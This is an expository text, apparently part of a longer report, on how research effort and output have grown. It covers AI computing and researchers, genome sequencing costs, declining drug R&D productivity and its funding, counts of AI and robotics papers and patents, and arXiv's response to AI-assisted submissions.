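Competition between companies can even reduce research. Ando and colleagues report that American firms cut their own R&D significantly when rivals in the same industry invest more, because a rival's invention may make theirs worthless. They write that Toyota dropped its research on battery-powered cars when competitors succeeded with theirs. Moretti and colleagues found some signs of the same effect between countries. Joy's argument therefore holds only where companies think they can still catch up, or where the market is growing fast enough for several to profit.

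### Computing power and researchers in AI

To study the effort behind growth in AI research, Douglas and Verstyuk counted the papers that the Web of Science classes as artificial intelligence and the patents that a European database returned for the same term. Over about five decades, the number of papers and patents per year doubled every ten years, while computing resources doubled every two years. If computing power alone drove AI research, as many people in the field believe, papers and patents should have grown much faster.

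Their explanation is that computers produce no research without people to use them. They describe research output Y with a standard formula from economics:

Y = B × K^0.2 × L^0.8

K is computing power, L is the number of researchers, and B is productivity, which is assumed to have no trend. Under this formula, 10% more computing power raises output by about 2%, and 10% more researchers raise it by about 8%. If computing power doubles every two years and the number of researchers stays constant, output doubles every ten years (2 / 0.2).

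Douglas and Verstyuk based the exponents on data from American research companies rather than fitting them to the AI data. Pay accounts for about 80% of the value these companies add, and in a competitive market each input's share of that value should equal its exponent. This makes the match with the AI data more impressive, but the method assumes that AI research resembles other commercial research. A laboratory that spends more on chips than on salaries would have a higher exponent for computing.

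The explanation is also incomplete, because the number of computer scientists in the United States grew faster than total employment, especially before 2000. With more researchers as well as more computing power, the formula predicts that output should double in less than ten years. Papers and patents grew more slowly than the formula implies, since they mostly lie above the prediction in the early decades and usually below it in the last one. Research productivity may have fallen, as Bloom and colleagues found elsewhere. The data on inputs may also be too broad, since K covers all computers in American private business and L includes systems analysts who never worked on AI.

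Performance improved faster than the number of papers grew, so a count of papers can understate how fast capabilities improve. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index from 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets on which researchers had tested AI programs. It rises when a program beats a record and when researchers introduce a new test. The index doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, as did their measure of chess programs' strength, and patents grew equally fast after 2012. These doublings depend on the scale used, so they do not mean that programs could do twice as many things.

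Douglas and Verstyuk add that the "AI winters", the periods of reduced funding from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000, do not stand out in their analysis. But their data cannot show that research was unaffected by the cuts, because they have only one figure for each decade before 2000. The number of papers could have fallen for several years and recovered without the drop appearing in those figures.

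By their account, almost all of the growth in computing power came from falling prices, and spending on computers rose much more slowly. Chip companies had raised their research effort 18-fold to keep Moore's law going, mostly to sell chips for purposes other than AI. This made computing cheaper for AI laboratories, so AI researchers gained a great deal from money that was never in an AI budget.

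If prices fall more slowly in future, AI can still get more computing power by taking a larger share of all computing. Its share had already begun to rise. Nvidia, the main maker of the processors used for AI, had revenue equal to 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. But AI's share of computing cannot exceed 100%, so AI companies would eventually have to spend much more on computers to keep up the old pace.

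## 1990 to 2026: biotechnology

Between 2001 and 2022, the cost of sequencing a human genome (reading the roughly 3 billion chemical letters, or bases, of its DNA) fell about 170,000-fold, a faster improvement than that of computer chips. But the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Companies and civilian health agencies paid for most of the research behind both trends, and armed forces paid for little of it.

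### The cost of reading a genome

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of DNA sequencing at the centres it funds since 2001. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain the calculation in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. The institute multiplies the cost of reading a million bases by 3,000, because a human genome has about 3 billion bases, and then by the number of times the machines must read each base for a reliable result. In September 2001 this came to $5,292 × 3,000 × 6, or about $95 million.

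| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 | $562 | 34 months |

The break came in January 2008, when the centres began reporting costs for machines that read many short fragments at once, instead of for the method used in the Human Genome Project. Short fragments are harder to piece together, so within months NHGRI raised the assumed number of readings per base from 6 to 30. The table therefore understates how much the machines improved. Over the same four years, the cost of reading a million bases fell about 4,400-fold, while the cost of a genome fell only about 920-fold.

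A forecast based on either of the first two periods would have been wrong. Extending the trend of 2001 to 2007 would have put the cost of a genome at $1.3 million in late 2011, about 170 times the actual figure. Extending the trend of the next four years would have put it at about a hundredth of a cent by 2022. Since 2011 the cost has fallen more slowly than the halving every two years that Moore's law would imply.

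NHGRI's series ends in 2022, but sequencing machines have kept improving. *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (Carlson, 2025) describes one that can sequence more than 30,000 human genomes a year and needs about an hour of human work to start a run.

Until 2009 the centres mostly sequenced other organisms, so NHGRI calculated what a human genome would have cost at the same rate. Its figures also leave out the cost of developing the technology, checking quality, assembling the sequence and interpreting it. The cost of learning something useful from a genome has therefore probably fallen by much less than 170,000-fold.

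### Carlson's curves

Robert Carlson, then at the Molecular Sciences Institute in Berkeley, began collecting figures on reading and writing DNA in 2000, often by phoning people for estimates. Carlson (2022) recalls that a reviewer of his first paper on the subject was "unaware of any data suggesting that sequencing is improving exponentially". His charts of these figures became known as Carlson curves, and writers often compared them with Moore's law. Carlson (2005), in *"Carlson Curves" and Synthetic Biology*, had already objected that he was not proposing such a law for biology.

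The price of writing DNA has fallen much less steadily than the price of reading it. By Carlson's figures, the price of a synthetic gene fell from $4 per base in 2003 to 2 cents in 2017, halving about every 22 months. The short strands from which manufacturers traditionally assembled genes fell only from 15 cents per base to 5 cents, halving about every nine years. Genes could become cheaper per base than these strands because manufacturers learned to make strands in tiny volumes on arrays. According to Stanford University's review, commercial gene synthesis has improved modestly over the past decade.

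Carlson's explanation is economic. Better electronic devices have usually needed more transistors, so progress in electronics increased the demand for them. A company that makes a product with engineered cells may need only one copy of the final DNA sequence, because the cells copy it. Demand for synthetic DNA grew, but Carlson estimates that its price fell about as fast, so the industry's total revenue hardly changed in ten years. Many manufacturers sold below cost and went bankrupt. DNA manufacturers therefore lacked the growing revenue that let chip companies keep increasing their research spending.

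### The growth of sequence databases

Cheaper sequencing filled public databases. The largest American collection of assembled sequences is GenBank, run by the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). According to *Essential nucleic acid omics*, it doubled about every two years from 2013 to 2024. The components listed in NCBI's *GenBank release 225.0* (2018) add up to 3.3 trillion bases, and NCBI's *GenBank release 257.0* (2023) gives 25.1 trillion, which implies a doubling time of 22 months. The components for October 2026 in NCBI's *Introducing the dbGaP Study Registration System* (2026) add up to 65.4 trillion, which implies that growth since 2023 has slowed to about 35% a year, a doubling time of about 28 months.

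Growth in raw data, which laboratories deposit before assembling it, has slowed more. The blogger jefftk (2023), in *Growth of Publicly Available Genetic Sequencing Data*, found that for five years laboratories had added about 12,000 trillion bases a year to the Sequence Read Archive, the main public store, so growth had become linear. *Efficient and accurate search in petabase-scale sequence repositories* also reports that deposits have slowed, and that the European archive now takes about 45 months to double.

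These databases contain only what laboratories share, so some of the slowdown could come from companies and hospitals keeping data private. Knowledge also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of bases, since researchers usually learn less from the thousandth genome of a common bacterium than from the first.

### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry R&D had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards. The decline is about 7.4% a year, or about a hundredfold over sixty years.

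The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a drug. According to Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, its approvals stayed at around 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, while spending per drug grew. The number of drugs approved per dollar of research spending halved every nine years, so with approvals constant, spending must have doubled in that time, growing exponentially at about 8% a year.

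Drug research became less productive even by a simple count of drugs, so the critics' objection about chips, that the fall in productivity depends on how one measures an idea, is weaker here. But the count gives the first COVID-19 vaccines the same weight as a drug that barely improves on an older one, and it doesn't adjust for the FDA demanding more evidence than it did in the 1960s.

The decline stopped around 2010. Charles River, a company that runs laboratory studies for drug makers, lists 20 new drugs approved in 2005 and 46 in 2025. Scannell calls the recovery modest compared with the earlier fall, and notes that the average new drug now has fewer eligible patients, partly because companies focus more on rare diseases. Even so, if the old trend had continued, the yield would have fallen by more than two-thirds between 2010 and 2025.

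The current cost of developing a drug is hard to establish because companies disclose little. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* compares two well-known estimates. One used public data on 63 drugs, mostly from small and medium-sized companies, and found a median of $985 million and a mean of $1.3 billion. The other used confidential data from ten large companies and found a mean of about $2.8 billion. Both include failed projects and the cost of tying up money for years. Moran (2025), in *Report shows increased pharma innovation despite rising R&D costs*, gives a more recent average of $2.23 billion and says it was still rising.

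Profits have recovered more clearly than productivity. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts large companies' expected return on drugs in late development at 4.3% in 2023 and 7.0% in 2025. Deloitte attributes much of the rise to a few companies with new obesity and diabetes drugs, and the median company expected only 4.0%. These returns depend on sales forecasts, so one very popular drug can raise them without research becoming more efficient.

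Drug approvals have grown more slowly than the number of drugs in development. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports that the number in development rose almost fourfold, from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, while yearly approvals roughly doubled. The number in development had fallen 3.9% by early 2026, partly because the data company Citeline changed how it collects its figures.

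### Why a cheaper step need not speed up the whole

Suppose that one step accounts for a share s of a project's cost and becomes k times cheaper. The total cost falls to:

(1 − s) + s/k

If a step that accounts for 5% of a project's cost becomes 100,000 times cheaper, the project still costs almost exactly 95% of what it did before. Making the step even cheaper would save practically nothing. The same arithmetic applies to time, and human trials often take years, however quickly a laboratory can read DNA.

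Cheap sequencing could still have saved money later by leading researchers to better drugs. Scannell thinks this rarely happened because laboratories lacked good ways to predict which drugs would work in people. They test candidates on cells, animals and computer models first, and when these tests predict poorly, too many drugs that will fail go on to human trials.

If 100 of 10,000 candidate drugs would work in patients, a laboratory test that passes 80% of the good candidates and 10% of the bad ones sends 80 good and 990 bad drugs into trials, or about 13 trials for each success. A laboratory that works ten times faster and tests 100,000 candidates finds ten times as many good drugs but still needs about 13 trials for each. If a better test passes only 1% of the bad candidates, the number of trials per success drops to just over two. Since human trials are expensive, the test's accuracy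 usually matters much more than its speed.

Past success may have made the problem worse. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure predicted human results well, so companies found good drugs for these conditions. When the patents expired, cheap generics left little profit for newer drugs. Generics rose from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to over 90%. Companies moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, where laboratory models are poor. They also have little reason to pay for better models, because once human trials prove an approach works, competitors can use it too.

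Scannell's account also explains the recovery since 2010. Genetic tests can identify patients whose disease comes from a single faulty gene, and researchers can build fairly accurate models of such diseases. Common diseases mostly have more complicated causes, and genetics has helped much less with them.

AI has so far sped up the early steps further. Stanford University reports that in 2025, 16% of the antibodies designed by the AI model Chai-2 attached to their targets, compared with under 1% in conventional laboratory screening. It also says researchers now need faster ways to test such designs. An antibody that attaches to its target in a laboratory may still fail to help a patient.

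### Public money before private money

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, helped create the market for sequencing machines. In 1988 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences proposed spending $200 million a year on it for 15 years. Wetterstrand and LoTempio note that this was more than double what the federal government had been spending on all genetics. NHGRI puts the final American cost at about $2.7 billion over 13 years, which includes maps, work on other organisms and research on ethics. Producing the human sequence itself cost between $500 million and $1 billion worldwide.

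According to Stanford University's review, public funding created a large demand for sequencing, and private investors quickly responded. Military orders had done the same for computer chips. But NHGRI's budget for sequencing centres peaked at $199 million in 2002 and was down to $123 million in 2008, when sequencing costs fell fastest, so growth in that budget cannot explain the sudden drop in costs. From 2004 the institute also gave grants to develop methods that could sequence a genome for $1,000, and companies invested in machines they could sell to many laboratories.

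NHGRI is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Congress doubled the NIH budget from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, an increase of about 15% a year. It then let the budget stagnate, and by 2013 inflation in research costs had reduced its purchasing power by about a fifth. The success rate of research grant applications fell from about 30% in 2003 to 20% in 2006.

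New grants can become scarce when a budget merely stops growing. Suppose every grant lasts four years and the budget has been growing by 15% a year. New grants then take up about 30% of the money. If growth stops, the agency can fund new grants only with the money freed when the oldest ones end. Those began three years before growth stopped, when the agency spent a third less on new grants, so spending on new grants falls by a third in a single year. Universities had meanwhile hired researchers and built laboratories, expecting more money, which increased the number of applicants.

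The doubling had no visible effect on Bornmann and colleagues' count of life science publications, but that count is a worldwide running total, so a few years of faster American growth would barely show in it.

NIH and companies mostly pay for different stages of drug research. *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* (Galkina Cleary, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) examined 356 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2019. It estimated that NIH had spent $1.44 billion on relevant research for each drug with a new biological target, or $599 million after allowing for basic research that contributed to several drugs. With comparable accounting, NIH had spent no less than companies had. This public research preceded the drugs, though some of them might have appeared without it.

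Members of the main American drug industry association invest about $100 billion a year in research, roughly twice the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Venture capital investment in young biotechnology companies is less steady. It peaked in 2021, during the pandemic, and fell sharply as interest rates rose.

In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled thousands of NIH grants, some of which were restored after lawsuits. It also tried to limit what NIH pays for universities' overheads to 15% of a grant's direct costs, but courts blocked the limit. For 2026 it asked Congress to cut the NIH budget by about 40%. Congress refused and appropriated nearly $49 billion, slightly more than the year before. By then, researchers whose grants had ended had already stopped work or dismissed staff.

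### How much of the money is military

Companies provide the largest share of funding for biotechnology research, and civilian health agencies provide most of the public money. Nader's description of research funding as military and corporate therefore fits biotechnology poorly.

The military's best-known contribution was to RNA vaccines, which give the body's cells temporary instructions for making a harmless part of a virus. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania showed how to alter RNA so that it no longer provoked a damaging immune reaction. DARPA began supporting RNA vaccines around 2011, when many drug companies still doubted them, and in 2013 it promised Moderna up to $25 million. The Defense Department provided about a fifth of the roughly $340 million the federal government spent developing these vaccines before the pandemic. NIH and the health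 department's biodefence agency, BARDA, provided the rest.

DARPA's money came early, so it may have mattered more than its share suggests. But Moderna had raised far more from private investors by 2020, so it is hard to argue that the company depended on DARPA. During the pandemic the government spent about $30 billion more on RNA vaccines, nearly all of it to buy doses. Military officials handled many of the contracts, but the money came mainly from health budgets. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 RNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million.

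Biodefence has a military purpose but mostly civilian funding. After the anthrax letter attacks of 2001, NIH greatly increased its research on dangerous germs. In 2004 Congress created Project BioShield, with $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. Hardly anyone but the government would buy such products, so a guaranteed order gave companies a reason to develop them. The project averaged $560 million a year, about 2% of the NIH budget. Its purchases do not count as defence R&D because the health department made them.

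The Defense Department also runs medical research programmes on subjects that Congress chooses, including breast cancer. These programmes received about $1.5 billion in 2024, about 3% of what NIH received. Their funding fell to $650 million in 2025. This research counts as defence R&D because the Defense Department funds it, though much of it has no particular military use.

The military share of funding could grow. In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, warned that China was overtaking the United States and proposed at least $15 billion of new federal spending over five years. If Congress appropriated the full $15 billion, it would add only $3 billion a year, about 6% of the NIH budget, and part of that would go to civilian research and manufacturing.

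## 2012 to 2026: how fast papers on AI and robotics have multiplied

By one widely quoted count, the number of AI papers doubles about every two years. By another, it takes eight years.

The faster figure comes from arXiv, a website where researchers post preprints, papers that no journal has reviewed yet. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) covers 143,000 papers posted there between 1992 and 2020 in four categories, mainly about machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples. The number of new papers per month doubled roughly every 23 months.

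The lower growth figure comes from the yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) gives about 102,000 AI publications for 2013 and 242,000 for 2023.

### Converting the two figures

A doubling time of D months corresponds to a yearly growth rate of:

g = 2^(12/D) − 1

With D at 23, this comes to 44% a year. For Stanford HAI's figures, the growth rate is:

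g = (242,000 / 102,000)^(1/10) − 1 = 9.0%

At that rate, the number of publications doubles in 8.0 years. It grew 2.4-fold over the decade, though Stanford HAI describes the increase as nearly a tripling. Tripling would have required growth of 11.6% a year.

Doubling every 23 months means growing 44% a year, or 37-fold in ten years. If AI publications had grown that fast from 102,000 in 2013, there would have been 3.8 million in 2023. That is more than Baker and colleagues' estimate of everything that mainstream science, technology and medicine journals publish in a year. The 23-month doubling therefore can't describe AI publications as Stanford HAI defines them.

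Growth has since slowed further. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, 6.3% more than in 2023. At that rate they would double in about 11 years, close to the ten-year doubling that Douglas and Verstyuk found over five decades. *Growth of global science* (2026) puts growth in all Web of Science publications at 5.5% a year between 2000 and 2021. AI grew clearly faster than science as a whole for most of the 2010s, but these two rates differ by less than one percentage point and come from different databases, so they are weak evidence that it still does.

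### Why the counts disagree

Krenn and colleagues counted only papers on arXiv, so their count also grows when more researchers post their work there. For example, if AI research grew by 9% a year while the share of AI papers on arXiv rose from 5% to 80% over ten years, the number on arXiv would grow by 44% a year. Once nearly everyone posted preprints, growth on arXiv would fall back towards 9%, even if research kept growing at the same rate.

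Stanford HAI uses OpenAlex, a free database that also covers journals, conferences and books. Repositories such as arXiv account for about a quarter of its AI publications in 2024. Many of the rest probably appeared as preprints first, but the low share suggests that the move to preprints may not explain the whole gap.

The measured growth also depends on how AI is defined. The arXiv categories that Krenn and colleagues chose centre on the methods that became popular in the 2010s. Stanford HAI uses software to classify English-language computer science papers by their titles and abstracts. Its definition includes older branches of AI, such as logic and systems built on stored knowledge, so fast growth in machine learning has less effect on its total.

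Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) uses figures from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. CSET includes Chinese-language papers and theses in its count, so growth in Chinese-language research raises that count but not Stanford HAI's.

Some of the growth came from computer scientists moving into AI. Stanford HAI reports that AI's share of computer science publications rose from 21.6% in 2013 to 41.8% in 2023. Dividing the number of AI publications by these shares gives about 472,000 computer science publications in 2013 and 579,000 in 2023, an increase of only 2% a year. Computer science publications outside AI fell from about 370,000 to 337,000. Researchers may have changed subject, or begun using machine learning on problems they already studied, which would be enough for the software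 to classify their papers as AI.

This source of growth has a limit. If every computer science paper published in 2023 had been about AI, there would have been only 2.4 times as many AI papers. In 2024 AI's share of computer science papers slipped to 40.9%.

### Robotics papers

Counts of robotics papers vary even more. *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026), a survey of nearly 50,000 arXiv papers, reports 80 new robotics papers in the first quarter of 2015 and over 3,100 in the first quarter of 2026. That is growth of about 39% a year, or a doubling every 25 months. The survey describes it as a doubling every three years, but that rate would have produced only about 1,000 papers in the first quarter of 2026.

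CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts English-language robotics articles by the countries where their authors work. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers in China published 64,020 of these articles, or 26% of the world total, which implies about 246,000 worldwide, or 41,000 a year. Stanford HAI counts only about 5,000 robotics papers in 2024, presumably because it leaves out those that its software doesn't also classify as AI.

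Growth is much slower in ETO's data than on arXiv. China's yearly output rose by 86% between 2019 and 2024, or about 13% a year. American output rose by 14%, or less than 3% a year, and Japan's by 1% over the whole period. Robotics researchers have long published in engineering journals and conference proceedings that arXiv does not include, so much of the 39% growth on arXiv probably comes from researchers starting to share their papers there.

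### Patents

AI patents have multiplied faster than AI publications. Patent offices granted 3,866 AI patents in 2010 and 131,121 in 2024, by Stanford HAI's count. That is an average increase of about 29% a year, or a doubling every two years and nine months. Growth slowed from 29.6% in 2023 to 8.2% in 2024.

China granted 74% of AI patents in 2024, up from less than 20% a decade earlier, so the world total now depends heavily on China's grants. The American share fell from 42.8% in 2015 to 12.1%, but American patents still received more than half of all patent citations to AI patents between 2010 and 2024. Stanford HAI found that 19% of American AI patents remained uncited after ten years, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. Patent examiners and applicants tend to cite patents from their own country, so citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the comparison suggests that the average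 AI patent in 2024 was not equivalent to the average one in 2010.

Patenting in general has not grown this fast. According to WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026), applications under the main international patent treaty grew by an average of 0.1% a year between 2020 and 2025. These are applications for protection in several countries, whereas Stanford HAI counts granted patents, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

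Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso (2026), in *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity*, counted robot patent families, each of which groups the patents that protect one invention in different countries. Yearly filings rose from under 2,000 in 2015 to nearly 6,000 in 2018, or about 44% a year. They found 58,359 families between 1980 and 2019. IPOS International's *Robotics Technologies and Applications* (2025) gives more than 262,000 robotics inventions for 2013 to 2022 alone, so the definition of a robot makes an even bigger difference than the definition of AI.

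Specialised branches of robotics have also grown quickly. The European Patent Office (EPO) found that inventions in assistive robotics, such as robots that help people with disabilities, increased more than 20-fold in the two decades after 2000. That is about 16% a year, but the yearly number peaked in 2020 at just under 600 patent families.

### Steady growth or bursts

Tang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, found that researchers posted AI papers on arXiv 148 times as fast in 2019 as in 1994. Doubling every 23 months would have multiplied the rate about 8,400 times over that period, so growth must have been much slower in the early years. Tang and colleagues used a wider set of categories, including robotics and computer vision, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

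Tang and colleagues divided the period into four stages and called 2000 to 2007 the "stable stage". The last stage, from 2014, is deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The number of deep learning preprints in 2019 was more than a thousand times the number in 1994. They took the stages from histories of AI rather than estimating them from the data, so the dates are not independent evidence of when growth changed.

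Guidetti and colleagues estimated the dates with a statistical test for abrupt changes in a series, which they applied separately to different areas of technology. For AI patents and for patents on robots that use AI, most of the breaks fell in 2010 and 2011. Patents on traditional robots changed earlier in several areas, such as in 1991 and 1999, and again around 2015. These results are evidence against a single exponential curve. They also suggest that the acceleration in patents began slightly before 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest and drew wide attention to deep learning. Because the data are yearly, however, the estimated dates could easily be off by a year or two.

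The evidence for another burst around 2017 is weaker. *Human-Centered AI and Autonomy in Robotics* (2025) finds that papers on AI and autonomy in robotics increased steadily from 2000 and much faster from 2017. It uses Scopus, a database of journals and conference papers, so a move to preprints cannot easily explain the change. But the study covers only a small part of the field.

More recent data show slower growth. In *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*, the economics blogger paulgp found that new machine learning papers on arXiv increased by 18% a year both from 2022 to 2024 and from 2024 to 2026. That is less than half the rate Krenn and colleagues found, although their figure combined four categories.

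| What researchers counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI preprints (Tang and colleagues) | 1994–2019 | 22% | 3.5 years |
| AI preprints (Krenn and colleagues) | Up to 2020 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| Machine learning preprints (paulgp) | 2022–2026 | 18% | 4.2 years |
| Robotics preprints (*The Sustainability Gap in Robotics*) | 2015–2026 | 39% | 2.1 years |
| AI publications (Stanford HAI) | 2013–2023 | 9.0% | 8.0 years |
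| AI publications (Stanford HAI) | 2023–2024 | 6.3% | 11.3 years |
| AI patents granted (Stanford HAI) | 2010–2023 | 31% | 2.6 years |
| AI patents granted (Stanford HAI) | 2023–2024 | 8.2% | 8.8 years |

The most recent year in a database often looks low because some records are added late, so Guidetti and colleagues left 2019 out of their analysis. But Stanford HAI's figures for 2023 hardly changed between its 2025 and 2026 reports, so late records probably explain little of the slowdown in 2024. One slow year is not enough to tell whether the number of AI publications is nearing a limit or will grow quickly again.

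Some outputs have not grown recently. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of AI models it considers notable for reasons such as record performance, historical importance or many citations. According to Stanford HAI, the list has 119 models for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025. Epoch AI adds older models as it finds them, so the recent totals may still rise. Training compute kept increasing over the same years, so the decline does not mean that developers were making less effort.

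The number of AI software projects has grown much faster than the number of papers. GitHub, a website for sharing code, had 1,549 AI projects in 2011 and about 5.6 million in 2025, an average increase of about 79% a year. Only 206,880 of the 2025 projects, less than 4%, had at least ten stars, which users give to projects they like, so most had attracted almost no attention.

### AI-written papers and the arXiv limit

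Language models now let people write papers with far less work. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Growth averaged 9.6% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the next two. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for help from arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators.

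Boboris, of arXiv, says AI tools contribute to the increase by making parts of research faster and easier. Some of the extra papers may therefore contain real results. But Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and says researchers also split one study into several papers. Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers.

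Gault also writes that computer science submissions have sextupled, but doesn't make clear over what period. A sixfold rise in the last two years is very unlikely. Total submissions rose by 19,794 in that time, so unless other subjects shrank, computer science would have to have made up less than a fifth of submissions in 2024. The increase more likely took place over the ten years since 2016.

arXiv had already tightened its rules several times. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, and in January 2026 it began to require an established author's endorsement for every newcomer. Since May 2026, authors who submit unchecked AI output have risked a year's suspension. CERN Courier (2026) lists the kind of evidence that can lead to one, including references to papers that do not exist and a model's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers.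 These rules can lower the number of papers on arXiv without any change in research.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two new submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so a large team can get round it by having co-authors take turns submitting.

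Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, but October has one more day, so the daily average rose by only about 1%. The increase might have been larger without the limit. If the limit eventually works, the number of submissions will depend more on how many people submit papers and less on how many papers each person produces.

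Paper mills add publications that contain no real research. They sell fabricated papers, or authorship, to researchers who need publications for their careers. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) found that the number of suspected paper-mill products was doubling every year and a half, compared with about every 15 years for all publications. Better detection could account for some of that growth, and suspected fakes are still a small part of the literature.

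### Economics papers did not surge

AI writing tools have not had the same effect everywhere. The number of papers was rising long before researchers had these tools, so paulgp compared growth from 2022 to 2024 with growth from 2024 to 2026. Annual growth in new arXiv papers rose only from 14% to 19% in economics and from 9% to 14% in statistics. Growth in working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which only its affiliated economists can post, rose from 5% to 9%. Growth clearly accelerated only at SSRN, the main archive for economics and finance, from about 5% to 10% a year, but paulgp considers those data the least reliable.

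The recent rise in submissions to the American Economic Association's journals is partly a recovery from an earlier fall. Between 2015 and 2020, the submission fee rose from $200 to $300 for non-members and from $100 to $200 for members. In 2025 the association's leading journal still received fewer papers than in 2018. These figures suggest that a modest fee can limit submissions, though the pandemic may also have contributed to the fall.

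paulgp also warns against a mistake that makes growth on arXiv look faster than it is. Each paper has a date for its first version and another for its latest. Anyone who counts by the latest date will assign an old paper to this year if its authors have just corrected it. The mistake can be large in AI, where Tang and colleagues found that authors had updated about a third of preprints at least twice.

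The steady 18% growth in machine learning is hard to reconcile with the doubling of all arXiv submissions in two years. paulgp counted papers that arXiv had posted, while Boboris counted all submissions, including papers that moderators later rejected. The extra submissions may also have been in other subjects or arrived after paulgp collected the data. Economists may use AI to finish their usual number of papers sooner or to drop weak ideas earlier, in which case their output would not grow even if the tools helped them a lot.

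### What a count of papers leaves out

The laboratories that build the most advanced AI systems publish less about them than they used to. Stanford HAI reports that companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and that developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models or how much data they were trained on. Companies working without outside partners wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022, but only six of the top 100 of 2024. Paper counts therefore omit some of these laboratories' work, as Price's counts omitted secret military research.

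Paper counts are better at showing how many people work in a field. Tang and colleagues found that new authors were joining AI research about 175 times as fast in 2019 as in the 1990s, and the number of papers grew by a similar factor. This fits Price's view that science grows mainly because more people do it. That may change if one person with a language model can write as many papers as a team once did.

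Papers may also contribute less new knowledge on average than they once did. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. They assumed that when a discovery replaces earlier work, later researchers cite the discovery and stop citing the work it built on. Their score for each paper is:

score = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

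A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and C the number that cite only the references. If these are 40, 10 and 50, the score is 0.3. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a paper that completely replaces earlier work scores 1. Park and colleagues measured citations over the five years after publication and found that the average score of papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field they studied.

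However, the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, so the average fell largely because other papers multiplied. If that is right, the number of papers grew exponentially while major breakthroughs came at a nearly constant rate, and important knowledge grew much more slowly than the paper count.

In *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues disputed the finding. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and C are both zero, and the paper scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. The database lists no references for many old papers, although most of the originals contain them. Suppose such papers fall from 30% to 2% of all papers as record-keeping improves, while the rest keep an average score of 0.02. The average across all papers then drops from 0.31 to 0.04 without any change in the research.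 Holst and colleagues attributed the reported decline to these missing references. The error was hard to notice because a plotting mistake had left the affected papers out of the charts.

Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains after excluding papers without references. The size of the decline is still in dispute. The original data on papers end in 2010, before the deep learning boom, so they cannot show whether AI papers have become less disruptive since then.

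## 2012 to 2026: companies become the main funders of AI

In 2004, 21% of new PhDs in AI from North American universities took jobs in industry. By 2020, almost 70% did, and companies were hiring AI professors at about eight times the 2006 rate. Deep learning requires large amounts of computing, and companies could afford both the computers and the researchers.

Universities could not keep up with companies. Academic demand for graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, rose 25-fold in about a decade on Canada's national research computers. The system could meet only a fifth of that demand. In 2021, the average image recognition model from a company had 29 times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as the average one from a university.

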